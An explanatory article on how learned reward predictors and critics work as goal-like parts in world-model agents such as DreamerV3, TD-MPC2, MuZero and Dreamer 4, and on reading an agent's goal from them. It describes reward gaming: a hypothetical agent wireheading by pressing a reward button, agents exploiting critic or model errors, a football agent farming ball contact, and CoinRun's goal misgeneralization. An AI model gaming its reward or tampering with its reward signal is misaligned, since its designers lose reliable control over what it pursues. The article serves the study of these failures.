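# Learned reward predictors and critics as goal modules in world-model agents

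## The parts of a world-model agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A world-model agent also learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and uses those predictions to practise or to choose its next move without trying everything for real. Such agents have reached superhuman play in Go and chess and have found diamonds in Minecraft. Most of them contain one learned part that predicts reward and another, the critic, that estimates long-run reward. These two parts resemble a goal that someone could inspect or replace, but whether they are the agent's goal depends on what each part does and when.

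### Reward, return and value

At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical overview of the field, illustrates this with a vertical corridor of five cells. The game ends when the agent reaches the top or bottom cell. In the three cells between them, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, the agent can step up or down. Stepping into the bottom cell gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0.

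The return is the sum of future rewards, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, an agent in cell 2 that takes two steps down earns a return of 0.9. If it goes up to cell 1 first, the same reward arrives two steps later and the return drops to 0.729, so an agent that maximises return takes the short route. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and from cell 2 that is zero in both directions. At γ = 1 the detour does not lower the return. In both cases the return gives an agent in cell 2 no guidance, although the reward at the bottom has not changed. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, along with the design of the reward, and it is fair to count γ as part of the goal.

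Value is the return an agent can expect from a state, given its policy (its rule for choosing actions). With γ at 0.9, cell 2 has a value of 0.9 for an agent that always steps down, but about 0.38 for one that chooses each step by tossing a fair coin. Value depends on both the reward and the policy, so it is an awkward basis for inferring the agent's goal.

### The four learned parts

The corridor is simple enough to work out exactly on paper, but a video game that the agent sees only as images is not, so the agent has to learn approximations.

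The world model is a learned network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. It usually works on a latent state, a compact internal vector that represents the present or an imagined situation, because predicting every pixel is slow and mostly unnecessary. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the version in DreamerV3, the best-known agent of this type. One network compresses each image into part of the latent state, another carries a memory of what came before, and a third predicts the next latent state. A decoder can turn latent states back into images, so people can see what the model predicts. Given five images of a maze and a list of actions, the model produced the next 45 frames. MuZero, a DeepMind agent for board games and Atari, has no decoder, so people can't view its imagined states directly.

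A world model alone predicts possible futures but does not rank them. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) notes that learning to predict a state "does not yet establish how much future reward it yields". A reward predictor and a critic provide that estimate.

The reward predictor estimates the next reward from a latent state and, in some agents such as MuZero, from the action as well. It learns from rewards that the agent received or that its training data contained. Many authors count it as part of the world model. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists it beside the encoder, the dynamics model and the decoder. But it can also be added later. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained the world model of their agent Dreamer 4 on Minecraft video without rewards, then added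 a reward predictor. They also designed the network so that the current task does not directly influence its predictions of the game, which keeps those predictions largely separate from the prediction of reward.

The critic is a learned value function that estimates the total discounted future reward from a state under the agent's current behaviour. Agents need it because they imagine only a short way ahead. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps with a discount factor of γ = 0.997. If rewards came at a steady rate, those steps would account for about 5 per cent of the return, and the critic's estimate would have to supply the rest. Using the estimate this way is called bootstrapping. Much of what DreamerV3 learns to pursue therefore comes from the critic's estimates rather than from imagined rewards.

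The actor is the policy network, which maps a latent state to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions.

### Where a goal might sit

A world-model agent's "goal" can refer to four different things, and arguments about it often switch between them.

The reward function is the process that issues the reward signal. In the corridor it is the rule that gives a reward of 1 at the bottom. It sits outside the agent, which only has predictions of it. Usage varies, though. Murphy's diagram shows an agent that computes its rewards internally, by comparing its state with a goal it holds, whereas in DreamerV3 the reward comes from the environment. The reward function is the designers' attempt to write down what they want, and the attempt can fail. Murphy's example is a football agent that gets a bonus for contact with the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.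 He also quotes the "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising expected cumulative reward, and remarks that its truth depends on what one means by goals. Even if it is true, the reward function describes what training pushes towards, and the trained network may have learned something else.

The reward predictor is the part of the agent closest to a copy of the reward function, but it is fitted to limited experience. If the bottom cell of the corridor was green throughout training, a predictor that responds to green and one that responds to the bottom cell would make identical predictions on all the training data. If a different cell were painted green, their predictions would differ, and only one would still match the reward function. An agent that then walks competently to the wrong cell shows goal misgeneralization, meaning that it learned the wrong goal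 even though the training reward was correct.

The critic presents a different difficulty, because a high value may mean that a state gives reward or only that it is a good state to pass through on the way to reward. Cell 2, for example, gives no reward but has a value of 0.9. The critic's values also change when the agent's behaviour changes, even if the rewards stay the same.

The actor selects actions but contains no scores, so an observer has to infer a goal from what it does. Training pushes it towards actions that the reward predictor and critic rate highly, but DreamerV3 also adds a bonus for randomness to keep the agent exploring, and Dreamer 4 adds a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour recorded in its dataset. Even if fully trained, neither actor would purely maximise its evaluator's scores.

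After plenty of training, the four may agree closely enough in familiar situations that nobody needs to choose between them. The choice matters when the agent encounters a new situation or someone edits only one part.

By contrast, an agent trained by policy search alone has no separate evaluator. Policy search, in Murphy's account, adjusts the policy directly to raise the expected return. Researchers often add a learned value function to reduce noise in the updates, but the method can work without one. In that basic version, the reward shapes the policy during training and is not used afterward. The trained agent is a network from observations to actions, with no reward predictor to query or critic to retrain, and any goal it has is implicit in that network. Murphy cites a result that any agent able to learn to reach arbitrary multi-step goals must be learning a world model implicitly. A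 large policy network might also develop something like an implicit evaluator, but nobody would know in advance where in the network to look for it.

### Acting from a trained actor and planning before each action

Agents use a world model in two ways, which Murphy calls background planning and decision-time planning. The reward predictor and the critic have quite different roles in each.

DreamerV3 trains its actor on sequences predicted by the world model, a method called imagination training. Each sequence starts from a latent state taken from stored experience. The actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the reward predictor estimates its reward. This repeats to the end of a 16-step window, where the critic estimates the rewards that would follow. Training then makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to higher totals than the critic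 had estimated. To act in the real game, the agent encodes the current image, updates its memory and samples an action from the actor.

DreamerV3 imagines the future only during training. When it acts, it samples actions from the actor "without lookahead planning" (Hafner et al.), so the common description of Dreamer as an agent that thinks ahead before it moves is wrong for this version. Once training has stopped, an engineer could delete the reward predictor and the critic without changing how the agent plays.

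A planner compares imagined action sequences each time it acts. It picks the best-scoring sequence, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. MuZero does this with a tree search. Starting from the present state, it follows promising branches through its world model until it reaches a state it has not yet examined, then uses the critic's estimate of that state to update the values of the moves that led there. TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots, samples a batch of whole action sequences, scores each by its predicted return, draws a new batch resembling the best ones, and repeats. Both agents also train an actor to suggest candidates for the search.

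| Part | What it contains | When DreamerV3 acts | When TD-MPC2 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The rule that issues rewards | Outside the agent | Outside the agent |
| Reward predictor | An estimate of the next reward | Idle | Scores the imagined steps |
| Critic | An estimate of return under current behaviour | Idle | Scores what lies beyond the last imagined step |
| Actor | Dispositions to act | Chooses the action | Suggests candidate sequences |

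Murphy sees flexibility as the main advantage of decision-time planning, because engineers can train the world model on data without rewards and then optimise whatever reward function they like. Planning also makes the agent slower, because it has to search before every move. Replacing the reward predictor in a planner may change the agent's next action, whereas a fully trained DreamerV3 agent will behave the same until someone retrains its actor.

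Both designs are in active use. MuZero dates from 2020, and *TD-MPC2* and the DreamerV3 preprint both came out in 2023. DreamerV3 appeared in *Nature* in 2025, a few months before Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 learned only from recorded play and obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It is the newest Dreamer listed on the website of its inventor, Danijar Hafner.

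The planning agent *VIGOR* (2026) builds on TD-MPC2 because, in its designers' comparison on six simulated control tasks, TD-MPC2 learned from less experience than the Dreamer agents. Newt, another descendant of TD-MPC2, trains a single world model that takes language instructions across hundreds of tasks, and plans at decision time (*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Zhou, Wu and colleagues (*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, 2026) split the search between two models, one that proposes nearby states to aim for and one that works out the actions. They report a 135 per cent gain over planning with a single-level model.

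Language agents also use this idea, sometimes with a very different evaluator. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports a rerun of WebDreamer, an agent that plans this way with a language model. The model writes three imagined continuations for each of three candidate actions. A value function scores each continuation ten times, giving 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise, and the agent takes the action with the highest average score. In this rerun, the value function is a general-purpose model with a prompt, so anyone can read the standard it is supposed to apply, though it may not apply that standard faithfully.

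### Two claims about a separate evaluator

One claim is that a separable value component makes an agent's goal easier to read and to correct. An engineer can give the reward predictor any situation, real or imagined, and see what reward it predicts. If the prediction is wrong, the engineer can retrain the predictor and keep everything the agent has learned about how the world works. Zidan and colleagues give this some support, noting that researchers can inspect a world model's imagined trajectories and that a learned world model can "in principle" be paired with new rewards or goals, while a policy trained without one is more tightly bound to its original reward. But their point concerns the world model, and being able to reuse it doesn't establish that people can understand the value component.

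The opposing claim is that the same component creates a risk, because the optimiser may find ways to raise the component's output that have nothing to do with what the designers wanted. The literature on world models covers part of this problem. Zidan and colleagues describe how long imagined rollouts drift away from the real environment and lead the policy to exploit the model's errors. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) lists the same weakness for Dreamer under the name "model exploitation". Agents without a world model avoid this failure, but those with a critic can still exploit the critic's errors.

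The opposing claim treats two different failures as one. Wireheading, or reward tampering, means raising the reward signal by interfering with the process that produces it. Critic exploitation means choosing actions or plans because the critic, the reward predictor or the world model overrates them. If the reward in the corridor came from a machine with a button in cell 1, an agent that learned to press the button all day would be wireheading. Its reward would increase, and a reward predictor that forecast a reward for each press would be accurate. Critic exploitation would occur if there were no button and the critic, trained on little data from cell 1, gave it a value of 5, when no state in the corridor can be worth more than 1. The agent would go there and receive nothing.

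Checking the reward signal helps distinguish these failures. If the signal rose because the agent tampered with the process that produces it, the evaluator may have made no errors. If the signal failed to rise as the evaluator predicted, the evaluator was wrong. The football agent that keeps touching the ball fits neither case, since its reward process is intact and its predictions may be right, but the designers wrote a bad rule. The remedies also differ, because more experience of cell 1 would lower the critic's estimate towards the true value, while more experience of the button would only teach the reward predictor, correctly, that pressing it produces reward.

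## How the reward predictor and critic are trained and used

Wireheading and critic exploitation both arise from the scores an agent assigns to its options. In DreamerV3, two small networks, the reward predictor and the critic, produce these scores and learn alongside the world model. TD-MPC2, MuZero and Dreamer 4 also have a reward predictor and a critic, but train them on different data and use them at different times.

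### From images to a latent state

DreamerV3 learns while it plays. It stores images, actions and rewards in a replay buffer, which holds up to five million steps, and trains on short sequences drawn from it. The *Nature* version of the paper, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, explains that all of DreamerV3's networks learn at the same time.

At each step of a stored sequence, a recurrent network updates a memory vector hₜ from the previous memory, the previous latent code and the previous action. An encoder takes hₜ and the current image xₜ and samples a discrete latent code zₜ. The pair sₜ = (hₜ, zₜ) is the latent state. A dynamics predictor predicts zₜ from hₜ alone, which lets the agent imagine without images.

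Like the decoder and the reward predictor, a continue predictor takes the latent state as input. It estimates cₜ, which is 1 while the episode continues and 0 when it ends.

The continue predictor affects what the agent pursues. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, and a penalty of 0.01 for each heart of health it lost. Death had no separate penalty, but it ended the episode. It therefore reduced the agent's return mainly by cutting off all later rewards, and the agent's estimate of that loss depends on the continue prediction cₜ.

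The world model minimises a sum of three losses, L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep, where

- L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) − ln p(cₜ | sₜ)
- L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)])
- L_rep = max(1, KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ))])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that the update treats as fixed. The prediction loss L_pred penalises the model for giving low probability to the image, reward and continue flag that occurred. L_dyn moves the dynamics predictor's prediction towards the encoder's code, while L_rep makes the code easier for the dynamics predictor to predict.

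If L_rep were weighted too heavily, the easiest way to minimize it would be to learn a code that holds almost no information, because such a code is trivial to predict. L_rep's small weight of 0.1 helps prevent this, as does a floor of 1 on both KL terms, below which neither is minimized further.

The reward predictor is trained by ordinary supervised learning. Its target at each step is the reward received at that step, and its loss has no term for later steps.

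### Which losses shape the latent state

Errors in reward prediction can also flow back into the encoder and the recurrent network, so the reward predictor could shape the latent state as well as predict from it. Hafner and colleagues tested this in DreamerV3 on 14 tasks with two variants, one that blocked the reward and value errors from reaching the latent state and one that blocked the image-reconstruction errors. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors.

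Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, ran a similar test of the previous version, DreamerV2, on 55 Atari games. They scored each game as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1, and averaged the results. The full agent scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 when reward errors were blocked and 0.01 when image errors were blocked. Blocking the reward errors lowered the score on 22 games, raised it on 15 and made little difference on 18. They suggest that a latent state not fitted to past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

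The result is less clear on another measure, the average score relative to a professional player, which fell from 11.33 to 6.18 when reward errors were blocked. A few games with enormous scores dominate that average, so the researchers prefer the capped average.

A Dreamer latent state is mostly a record of what the images show, and the reward predictor estimates rewards from it. In DreamerV3 that predictor has one hidden layer, while the actor and the critic each have three. This design favours a clean separation between knowledge of the world and knowledge of reward. But the reward predictor can't respond to anything the latent state leaves out. Video Pinball was the one clear disappointment among DreamerV2's Atari results, and the researchers suspect that the reconstruction objective did little to make the model represent the ball, which occupies a single pixel.

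### Imagined trajectories and the λ-return

The actor and critic train on imagined trajectories of length T = 16. The hyperparameter list gives a horizon of 15, which is consistent with this length if the starting state is counted. The reward predictor, continue predictor and critic each produce an output for every imagined state, and no real rewards are used at this stage.

DreamerV3 then works backwards through the trajectory and computes a target for every state, called the λ-return:

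Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁], and at the last state R_T = v_T

Here vₜ is the critic's estimate for state t, the discount factor γ is 0.997, and λ is 0.95. λ sets how much the target relies on imagined rewards rather than the critic's estimates. At λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's discounted estimate of the next state. At λ = 1, it is the discounted sum of all the imagined rewards plus the critic's discounted estimate of the final state. DreamerV3's setting is close to λ = 1.

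In this formula, the value added to the reward rₜ is that of the next state, vₜ₊₁. The DreamerV3 preprint and the Dreamer 4 paper print vₜ instead. The DreamerV2 paper prints vₜ₊₁, as do *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) and *R2-Dreamer* (2026), which both kept DreamerV3's actor and critic training unchanged. Only the next-state form makes sense, because vₜ already includes an estimate of rₜ, so adding the two would count that reward twice.

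Because the λ-return includes the critic's estimate at every step, imagined rewards directly make up even less of it than the 5 per cent that a plain 16-step sum would give. If rewards came at a steady rate, they would make up about 3 per cent of the λ-return at the first state.

### A wrong reward, worked by hand

Take a trajectory of three states with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, next-state indexing as above, and no predicted end to the episode. The reward predictor outputs r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. The critic outputs v₂ = 0.8 and v₃ = 2. The trajectory stops at state 3, so R₃ = v₃ = 2, and the other returns follow:

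R₂ = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 2.8

R₁ = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 2.8) = 1.62

Now suppose the reward predictor wrongly outputs r₂ = 5. R₂ becomes 6.8, and R₁ becomes 3.42, more than double its previous value, even though state 1 has not changed.

The actor learns from the difference between the return and the critic's earlier estimate, R₁ − v₁. If v₁ = 2, the correct reward gives a difference of −0.38, so training makes the action taken in state 1 less likely, while the wrong reward gives +1.42 and makes it more likely. An overestimate by the critic has a similar effect, as the last column shows.

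| | Correct | Reward predictor wrong (r₂ = 5) | Critic wrong (v₃ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₃ | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| R₂ | 2.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| R₁ | 1.62 | 3.42 | 3.24 |
| R₁ − v₁, with v₁ = 2 | −0.38 | +1.42 | +1.24 |

Each step backwards multiplies the reward error by γλ, which is 0.45 in this example, so an error of 4 in r₂ adds 1.8 to R₁. With DreamerV3's settings the factor is about 0.947, and 58 per cent of an error remains after ten steps. The actor can therefore learn to head for a wrongly scored state from several steps away. The critic also trains on these returns, so the error enters its estimates, which are then used to compute the next targets.

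*On Training in Imagination* (2026) treats the learned reward model as a separate source of error, with its own allotment of training samples. Under assumptions about how smoothly rewards and transitions vary, it bounds the loss of return by a sum in which dynamics error and reward error each have their own coefficient. Training the dynamics model on more data therefore does not reduce the reward term.

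DreamerV3's reward predictor trains on latent states that the encoder has corrected with real images, but in imagination it scores states that the dynamics predictor produced without this correction. To address this mismatch, *Perception into Imagination* (2026), which adapts a Dreamer agent to navigation, adds a second reward loss. The model rolls forward along recorded actions without seeing further images, and the reward predictor learns to predict the recorded rewards from the resulting states. This loss updates only the reward predictor, not the world model.

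### How the critic and the actor learn

The critic outputs a probability distribution over returns, and vₜ is the mean of that distribution. Its loss is

L_critic = −Σₜ ln p(Rₜ | sₜ)

so training raises the probability that it gives to the λ-returns. A distribution suits the job better than a single number, since the same state may lead to a large return on some occasions and almost nothing on others.

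The critic and the reward predictor both represent numbers with a two-hot encoding. The network outputs probabilities over a fixed row of bins, each standing for a value, and the training target splits its weight between the two bins nearest the true number. With bins at 1 and 2, for example, a return of 1.62 puts 0.38 on the first and 0.62 on the second. The agent reads out a prediction by averaging the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. Rewards differ enormously in size between tasks, and with squared error a very large target can make training diverge. The two-hot loss depends only on the probabilities, not the bin values, so a reward of 10,000 produces no larger an update than a reward of 1.

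Other agents also treat reward and return prediction as classification. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) lists this among the changes that let its agent learn more from the same amount of experience.

DreamerV3's bins are spaced exponentially from about −485 million to +485 million. Because the range is so wide, DreamerV3 sets the output weights of the reward predictor and the critic to zero at the start of training. With zero weights, every bin gets the same probability, and the positive and negative bins cancel to give a prediction of 0. With random weights, a probability of one in ten thousand on the top bin would add about 48,500 to the prediction, and the untrained actor would spend its first updates training on false rewards. Hafner and colleagues found that random initial weights could produce large predicted rewards and delay the start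 of learning, and that zeroing the weights fixed this.

The critic's training targets include its own outputs, so its errors can compound. DreamerV3 keeps a slowly changing copy of the critic and penalises the critic for moving away from it. The documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library calls this copy the "slow critic".

DreamerV3 trains its critic on replayed sequences as well as imagined ones, with a loss weight of 0.3 for replay and 1 for imagination. The replay targets combine the rewards the agent actually received with the λ-returns of imagined trajectories that start from the same states. The replay loss is meant for environments where rewards are hard to predict, because the critic can still learn about a rare reward from replay if the reward predictor misses it.

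The actor has no such channel. It trains on imagined trajectories alone, as *R2-Dreamer* notes of the same procedure, so whatever it learns about reward has passed through the reward predictor or the critic. Its loss is

L_actor = −Σₜ [ sg((Rₜ − vₜ) / max(1, S)) ln π(aₜ | sₜ) + ηH ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the actor gives to the action it took. H is the entropy of the actor's choices, and ηH is the bonus for randomness, with η = 0.0003. S is the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns. Dividing by it lets one value of η work for tasks with very different rewards. The floor of 1 stops the division from magnifying noise when rewards are rare and all the returns are tiny.

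### TD-MPC2: scores that choose the next action

TD-MPC2 directly uses the scores from its reward predictor R(z, a) and critic Q(z, a) each time it acts. Both take the action as an input. The model's actor is called the policy prior, and the model has no decoder.

Training uses stored real experience. For a run of consecutive steps, the loss adds up three errors: how far the predicted latent state lies from the encoder's version of what came next, how badly the model predicted the reward, and how badly the critic predicted its target. That target is

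q = r + γQ̄(z′, p(z′))

where r is the real reward, z′ the next latent state, p(z′) the action that the policy prior would choose there, and Q̄ a slowly changing copy of the critic. Since reward and value errors help to shape the latent state, and no decoder competes with them, TD-MPC2's latent state holds less that is unrelated to the task than a Dreamer state does.

To act, TD-MPC2 scores each candidate sequence of actions over H steps:

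score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H)

The planner uses a horizon H of 3 and runs six rounds, or eight when the robot has many joints to control. Each batch holds 512 sequences, 24 of them from the policy prior, and the best 64 shape the next batch. After executing the first action, the planner starts the next search from its previous plan, shifted by one step.

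Because the sum includes only three predicted rewards, the critic's estimate usually determines which sequence the planner chooses. Suppose γ = 0.99. One sequence has a predicted reward of 1 at every step and a final state with an estimated value of 5, so it scores 7.8. Another has no reward until the third step, where it gets 1, but its final state has an estimated value of 10, so it scores 10.7. The planner chooses the second sequence because of the critic's estimate, which it cannot check. With steady rewards, the three predicted rewards would make up about 3 per cent of the total, the same share as in DreamerV3.

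The share contributed by the three rewards depends on the discount factor γ, which *TD-MPC2* sets according to episode length. Tasks that last 500 decisions use a γ of 0.99, and tasks that last 100 use 0.95. At 0.95, the three rewards account for about 14 per cent. Two robots with the same reward function can therefore weigh near and distant rewards quite differently if their episodes differ in length.

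TD-MPC2 trains five critics and builds each target from the lower estimate of two critics picked at random. This reduces overestimation but does not eliminate it. The reduction matters a great deal when a planner searches for the highest estimate. The five critics take up about 59 per cent of the parameters in the standard model, and the reward predictor about 12 per cent.

One version of the agent, with 317 million parameters, learned 80 tasks. Every component takes as input a learned vector that identifies the task, so the same reward predictor gives different scores for different tasks. Tasks that shared a robot body or objects tended to have more similar vectors than tasks that shared an objective, such as walking or running, which suggests that the goal can't easily be read from the vector.

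*TD-MPC2* beat DreamerV3 across the benchmarks its designers chose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control as of the mid-2020s, but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### MuZero: scores that guide a search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero as three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and an action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The third takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy, which is a set of move probabilities.

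At each branch of the search tree, a simulation picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy favours and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, it updates the average for every move on its path, using the predicted rewards along the way plus the discounted value of the new position. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari, and chose its move according to how often the search had visited each option.

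MuZero trains all three functions together over five imagined steps. The reward target is the observed reward, and the policy target is the search's visit distribution. In Atari, the value target combines a run of observed rewards with the value that a later search produced, so the critic estimates how well the agent does when it uses search. In Go, chess and shogi, there is no reward until the game ends, and the value target is the final result. The reward predictor therefore contributes almost nothing in these games, and the value function provides the evaluation.

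MuZero's latent state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. No loss requires it to resemble the board or the screen, whereas Dreamer trains its latent state to reconstruct observations.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested the trained Atari agent with a single simulation, which amounts to playing the policy's preferred move, and it still played well. They infer that the policy had absorbed most of the benefit of searching. So even in a planning agent, the actor can retain much of what it learned from the evaluator.

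### Dreamer 4: reward and value on top of a video model

Unlike the agents above, which collect experience as they learn, Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Nearly all of its roughly two billion parameters are in a model that predicts video, and the parts that concern reward are small additions.

Training ran in three phases:

1. A tokenizer learned to compress video frames, and a dynamics model learned to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and from keyboard and mouse actions.
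2. The researchers added an input that names the current task, and small output networks ("heads") that predict the player's next actions and the reward. There were 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. The rewards were yes-or-no labels that the researchers derived from events logged in the recordings.
3. They froze the video model, added a value head, and trained only the policy and value heads on imagined play. The value head learned from λ-returns with γ = 0.997, much as in DreamerV3.

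In the second phase, half of the training data consisted of sequences in which the player accomplished one of the tasks, and the other half was an ordinary sample. Video prediction was trained only on the ordinary half. A world model trained mainly on successes would have predicted success too often, and the actor would then have trained on those overly optimistic predictions.

The actor's update also differs from DreamerV3's. It uses only the sign of Rₜ − vₜ, making actions with returns above the estimate more likely and the rest less likely. A penalty keeps the actor close to a frozen copy of the policy it learned by imitation. In the worked example, the reward error flipped the difference from −0.38 to +1.42, so Dreamer 4's actor would wrongly make the action more likely, just as DreamerV3's would. An error ten times larger would do no further harm in that update, though the value head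 would still learn from the inflated return.

Comparing Dreamer 4 with a version that stopped after the second phase isolates the contribution of the evaluator. That version had the same world model but only imitated human players. Hafner and colleagues ran 1,000 hour-long episodes for each agent:

| Milestone | Imitation only | With imagination training |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
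| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Training the agent on predicted rewards and values made little difference on the easy steps but helped a lot on the hard ones. It also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The agent obtained a diamond in about seven of every thousand episodes.

The reward predictor learned only whether each separate task was done, so it did not fully contain the goal of getting a diamond. During evaluation, the researchers steered the agent through a fixed, human-written list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds. DreamerV3 had no such list in Minecraft and had to learn the order of the 12 items from the rewards.

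Offline training also removes a way to correct the reward predictor's errors. If DreamerV3's reward predictor overrates a situation, the actor will tend to go there and receive less reward than predicted. That experience is stored in the replay buffer, where the reward predictor can learn from it. Dreamer 4 froze its reward predictor before imagination training began and collected no new experience from the game, so any error in the predictor would remain uncorrected.

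### What the two outputs represent

The reward predictor estimates the reward for a single step from a latent state. In DreamerV3, it learns from rewards the agent itself received, and in Dreamer 4, from recordings of human players that were labeled with rewards afterwards. It is trained only to match those rewards, so if the reward function is wrong, an accurate predictor is wrong in the same way.

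The critic's output combines several factors that an observer would like to separate. In the corridor example, these were the rewards, the discount, and the actor's competence. A change in the actor's competence alone raised the value of cell 2 from about 0.38 to 0.9. Dreamer agents train the critic mostly in imagination, so its output also depends on the world model's predictions of what leads to what.

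In TD-MPC2, the critic learns to estimate the return from following the policy prior, but the planner chooses the agent's actions. The critic therefore evaluates a somewhat weaker policy than the one the agent uses.

The critic's output doesn't separate the size of a reward from the actor's chance of reaching it. Suppose DreamerV3's critic gives a state a value of 0.49, and the only reward in reach is ten steps away. The reward could be 1 with an actor that reaches it half the time, or 0.5 with an actor that always reaches it. The reward predictor, applied to the state where the reward arrives, would give 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

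## Reading an agent's goal from its reward predictor and critic

An engineer can give a trained DreamerV3 agent any sequence of images and actions and get back a predicted reward and a value for the situation at the end. These numbers take very little compute to produce, but it is less clear how much we can learn from them about the agent's goal. Much of the evidence comes from critics in simpler agents and from separately trained reward functions, rather than from world-model agents.

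### What an engineer can inspect

The simplest way to inspect a reward predictor or critic is to compare its outputs on two versions of a scene that differ in one respect, such as whether a coin is present. If the predicted reward stays the same, the coin has no influence on the predictor, at least in that scene. The engineer can draw the scene by hand or choose one that would be dangerous to visit. DreamerV3's latent state includes memory, and a single image with an empty memory is itself an unusual situation, so a fair test also supplies the frames and actions that led up to the image.

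An attribution map shows which parts of an image an output depends on. One method computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. Another blurs one region at a time and records how much the output changes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied both methods to learned reward functions in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, which an engineer can then test with hand-made inputs.

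If the agent also has a decoder, the engineer can run the actor in imagination, decode each latent state into an image, and print the predicted reward and value beside it. A person can then see which imagined event made the predicted reward or value jump.

Scoring a whole trajectory by its predicted rewards can misrank it if the score includes states imagined after the episode ends. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 agents on small grid worlds and ranked imagined 15-step trajectories by their discounted predicted rewards plus the critic's value for the last state. In a short task with lava, 99.7 per cent of the trajectories ended before step 15, but the model kept generating latent states after the end, and the score included them. In 10 to 38 per cent of the trajectories ranked in the top quarter, the agent had walked into the lava.

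Discounting everything after a probable ending caused the opposite error in longer tasks. Trajectories that reached the goal now scored below trajectories that wandered and ended in a high-value state. Nijjer fixed this by ranking every trajectory with enough predicted reward along the way above those with only a high value at the end. This separated imagined successes from imagined failures perfectly on both kinds of task.

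### The case for reading the evaluator and not the policy

Michaud and colleagues argue that a goal is usually simpler than the means of achieving it. In an example they borrow from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect the complexity of human objectives to stay constant or grow slowly while the policies of more capable agents keep getting more complicated. If they are right, policies will become harder to interpret much faster than reward functions will.

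Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of an agent's goal, because when an agent fails, its designers can't easily tell whether it learned the wrong objective or never learned how to achieve the right one. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, add that training a policy just to check a reward function can take a great deal of compute, and that nobody can train one in every environment where the reward might later apply. Querying the reward function directly avoids both problems.

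Reading the goal from these modules also avoids the difficult task of inferring it from the policy. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes planning as deriving a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a goal from a policy and a world model. Someone who has only a policy network lacks the world model needed for that inference. Even if they have both, several goals may fit the same behaviour.

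This argument is strongest for a planner such as TD-MPC2, whose reward predictor and critic help choose each action. DreamerV3 uses neither when it acts, so their outputs indicate only what training pushed the actor towards, and the actor may have learned something else.

### CoinRun: a critic and an actor with different goals

The best-known test of whether actor and critic agree is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a model-free method in which a critic helps to train the actor. The actor and critic shared their image-processing layers. The agent had no world model or reward predictor, so only the critic was available to read.

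CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin, which ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right beside a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, because the reward function was correct throughout. The agent could learn to go right instead of getting the coin because both earned the same rewards in every training level.

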